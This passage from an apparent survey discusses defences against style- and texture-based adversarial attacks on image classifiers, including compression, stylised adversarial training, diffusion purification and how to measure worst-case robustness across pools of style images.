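Nobody had adapted any of these four defences to changes of style. The attack was not adapted to the defences either, because Cao and colleagues used attacked videos that they had computed against undefended classifiers. An attacker who knew about ComDefend could include it in the search and would probably do better.

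### Compression and adversarial training against tAdv

Bhattad and colleagues tested their texture attack, tAdv, in a similar way. They generated the adversarial images on an undefended ResNet-50, then applied JPEG compression or feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image. They also tested the images on two versions of ResNet-152, one of them adversarially trained. The table gives the misclassification rate in percent for four versions of tAdv and two conventional attacks.

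| Defence | tAdv | Conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 99–100 | 100 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 31–36 | 12–13 |
| 32 levels per colour | 90–94 | 31–87 |
| 16 levels per colour | 53–68 | 12–29 |
| Smoothing over 3 by 3 pixels | 35–43 | 15–22 |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 11–22 | 1 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 2–7 | 1 |

Texture survives processing better than a conventional perturbation, but JPEG compression still defeated about two-thirds of the attacks. At a texture weight of 250, a single round of the attack worked 33% of the time after compression, not far above the 25% that texture achieved without an adversarial loss. Compression may therefore remove most of the adversarial changes and leave the texture.

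Most of adversarial training's apparent protection against texture in the last row comes from switching networks, since at least 78% of the attacks also failed against the ordinary ResNet-152. Adversarial training cut the remaining errors by a factor of about three to five. None of these defences was adapted to texture, and the attack did not use the gradients of any defended model.

Xu and colleagues did use the defended models' gradients in their feature-space attack on adversarially trained models. The attack changes the means and spreads of a network's channels. In untargeted tests, one defended ImageNet network correctly classified 51.25% of unaltered photographs, 12.50% after a conventional attack and 1.25% after the feature-space attack. Accuracy fell below 12% for every defended model they tested. The attack differs from tAdv, so access to the defended model may not explain all of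 the difference in results, but a low success rate for images computed on another network is clearly weak evidence of safety.

A detector that adds noise and measures how the network's responses shift did no better. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.61% of conventional attacks but only 0.04% of feature-space attacks, which is below its 0.95% false-positive rate on normal images.

### Training on changes of style

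The simplest defence aimed at style is to train on restyled images. Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2018, using a version of ImageNet in which they had given each image the style of a randomly chosen painting. Because the style is random, it doesn't help predict the label, so the network has to learn from the features that style transfer preserves, mainly shape.

Training on stylised images makes networks rely more often on shape than on texture, but they still do not recognise objects as people do. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* traced the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained this way and found that they still depended on small, texture-rich patches rather than the whole object. An attacker who restyles those patches might still succeed. The training styles were also random, whereas an attacker looks for the style most likely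 to cause a misclassification.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the method to networks that label every pixel. It divides each picture into polygonal cells and applies style transfer to each cell separately. This resembles the patchwork of styles in LocalStyleFool more closely than restyling the whole picture does.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that training with language also makes models favour shape. Restyling can still mislead models that learn from captions, as the vehicle-repainting attack described earlier did with vision-language models.

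Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, put style into adversarial training. For each training image, they pick a random image from another class. One gradient step then moves the training image towards this second image in three ways at once: in its Gram matrices, its deep features and its predicted label. The network must still give the altered image its original label, and a further loss controls the distances between features:

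$$L_m = \max\big(d(x,\bar{x}) - d(x,x_t) + m,\; 0\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the features of two images, *x* the original, *x̄* its altered version, *x_t* the image from the other class and *m* a margin. If the altered version is 3 from the original, the other image is 5 from the original and the margin is 4, the loss is 2. Training can reduce the loss to zero by bringing the altered version to within 1 of the original or pushing the other image out to 7.

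The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack is an iterative one with 100 steps, which reduced the ordinary networks to almost zero.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean images | Defended network, clean images | Defended network, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 71.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.2 | 96.2 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0 | 74.1 | 40.6 |

Accuracy on clean images drops by one to five percentage points, a small loss for adversarial training. TRADES, a standard method, scored 84.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images at its most robust setting.

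The gains may be partly an artefact of the attacks used. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, report that adversarially trained networks of the same general design kept at most 66.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks with the same cap. A true accuracy of 71.8% would be surprising for a method from 2020. However, Naseer and colleagues checked for some common signs of misleading gradients and found none.

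The bigger problem for restyling is that pixel values can change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so an image can take on only a faint trace of the other image's style. Naseer and colleagues did not test fully restyled images. When they compared the three training signals, they also found style the least useful by itself, behind content and the predicted label.

Their tests on ordinary image damage also hint at how the defence would handle a change of style. The defended network did much better than the ordinary one on images with random noise (90.4% against 78.6%), but slightly worse when the contrast changed (88.9% against 92.1%), saturation increased (91.4% against 93.3%) or fog was added (86.9% against 91.8%). Changes in contrast, saturation and fog alter the colours of the whole picture, so they are closer to a change of style than noise is.

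Xu and colleagues trained directly against larger changes in feature statistics. In a preliminary study, they trained three networks, each on a different attack, and measured how much this reduced the success of four attacks. A dash means they report no benefit.

| Trained against | Feature-space attack | Hue and saturation attack | Attack by Bhattad and colleagues | Conventional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
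| Feature-space attack | 27% | 13% | – | – |
| Attack by Bhattad and colleagues | – | – | 34% | 38% |
| Conventional attack | – | – | 22% | 55% |

Training on one way of changing style gave little protection against another. Cao and colleagues expect the same difficulty with StyleFool, because an attacker can vary the perturbation by choosing a different style image. They did not try adversarial training, so this prediction is untested.

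### Cleaning the image first

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and try to repair its input. The standard method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

where *x′* is the attacked image, ε is random noise and *a* sets how much of the image remains. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and *a* is 0.8, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. A conventional perturbation of 0.06 shrinks to 0.05 and is lost in the noise. A colour shift of 0.5 stays at 0.45, as large as the noise, and it is the same across the whole surface. Averaged over 1,000 pixels, the noise falls to about 0.014, so the shift stands out clearly and the diffusion model will probably keep it.

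Adding more noise would hide larger changes but also destroy more of the picture. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found this trade-off on ImageNet, where more noise made classifiers more robust but less accurate on clean images. No amount of noise solves the problem of altered images that already look realistic, such as a photograph of a rusty sign, because the diffusion model moves images towards realistic pictures.

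Purification can make an attack more successful. *NatADiff* (2025) applied DiffPure to images from several attacks and tested them on nine classifiers. DiffPure lowered the average success rate of DiffAttack, which alters images through an image generator, from 47.2% to 40.7%, but raised that of NCF, which borrows colours from other photographs, from 35.0% to 58.2%. The paper attributes the rise to unusual colours, which lead the diffusion model to rebuild the image wrongly.

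Some of that increase occurs because purification damages any image. Conventional attacks computed on ResNet-50 hardly affected the other eight classifiers, which misclassified about 7% of those images before purification and 22% after. For NCF, the same classifiers' error rate rose from 30% to 57%. General damage could therefore account for about 15 of the 27 percentage points, and the remaining 12 fit the explanation about colours.

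Dai and colleagues designed a purifier to defend against unrestricted attacks. It blurs the image, then fills in new detail with a diffusion model made for enlarging pictures. Against AdvDiff, which generates adversarial images from scratch, ImageNet accuracy was 42% to 43%, compared with 25% to 27% for four earlier purifiers. Against DiffAttack it was 66%, compared with 59% to 62%. The improvement against DiffAttack comes entirely from better accuracy on clean images, since the attack lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points with the new purifier and by 7 to 9 with the earlier ones. Neither attack copies the style of a reference picture. Blurring should remove fine grain from a copied texture, but patches of rust many pixels wide would survive it.

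Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, take a more promising route for large changes. They assume that the defender knows the kind of change, described by a function *f*, but not its settings ε. The method searches for the clean image *x* and the settings that together best explain the attacked image:

$$\max_{x,\varepsilon}\; \log p(x) + \log p(\varepsilon) + \log p(x' \mid x,\varepsilon)$$

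The first term favours realistic images, the second favours plausible settings, and the third requires *f*(*x*, ε) to reproduce the attacked image. On traffic signs that attackers had blurred, distorted or partly covered, the defence's accuracy averaged 70.8%, compared with 43.2% for standard purification and 33.8% for adversarial training.

Nan and colleagues did not test the method on changes of style. It could in principle treat a style as the unknown settings, for example as the mean and standard deviation of each channel. But blur has at most a few dozen settings, while a layer with 512 channels has 1,024 such statistics, so many more combinations of image and style could produce the same picture.

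Every purification result depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that break diffusion purifiers by computing gradients through every denoising step. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one such attack, limited to pixel changes of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, left a purified classifier with a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, compared with about 71% on clean images. The attack processed only 16 images a day on a high-end graphics card. The purifier by Dai and colleagues has not been fully tested in this way, because its blurring step blocks gradients and their attack computed gradients through only the diffusion model. An attacker could replace the blurring step with an ordinary blur, whose gradient is easy to compute.

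### Which styles should a defender test?

A defender who wants to measure robustness to restyling has to know whether any style image would fool the classifier. Suppose 2% of the images in a pool would fool it on a given photograph. A defender who tested ten style images drawn at random would miss all of them 82% of the time, and would need to test about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker who can search a pool of 1,000 needs only one of the roughly 20 that work. Choosing the ten test images by hand may be no better than drawing them at random, since people will think of rust and snow but probably not of the zebra stripes that made a classifier predict "frog".

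Average accuracy understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the style, even when the test includes the harmful styles. Suppose a defender tests ten photographs in five styles, and each style fools the classifier on a different photograph. Average accuracy is 90%, but an attacker who can choose the style for each photograph succeeds on five of the ten, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. In practice, taking the best of 500 random draws instead of a single one in the colour attack by Yuan and colleagues more than doubled Inception-v3's error rate.

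A robustness figure should therefore state which pool of style images the defender used and how the search worked. Without these details, a figure such as "73% accuracy under style transfer" means little. Others can check and try to lower a figure such as "34% accuracy under the worst of 500 styles for each photograph, ranked by the defended model's own loss". This figure is still only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because adding styles to the pool can lower it but never raise it. If the defended model was trained on styles, the test pool should come from a different source.

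The search should also run on the whole defended system, including any purifier, but this can be very slow. At the speed reported in *Keep It Real*, trying 500 styles on one photograph would take a month. A defender will usually have to rank the styles by a faster method first and attack with only the top few, and a poor ranking would make the defence look stronger than it is.

A search for the most harmful style may also go wrong by producing images whose subject is unrecognisable. A classifier that misses a stop sign obscured by purple marbling has not made a mistake. The defender should therefore have people label the most harmful images and exclude any whose subject they cannot recognise.
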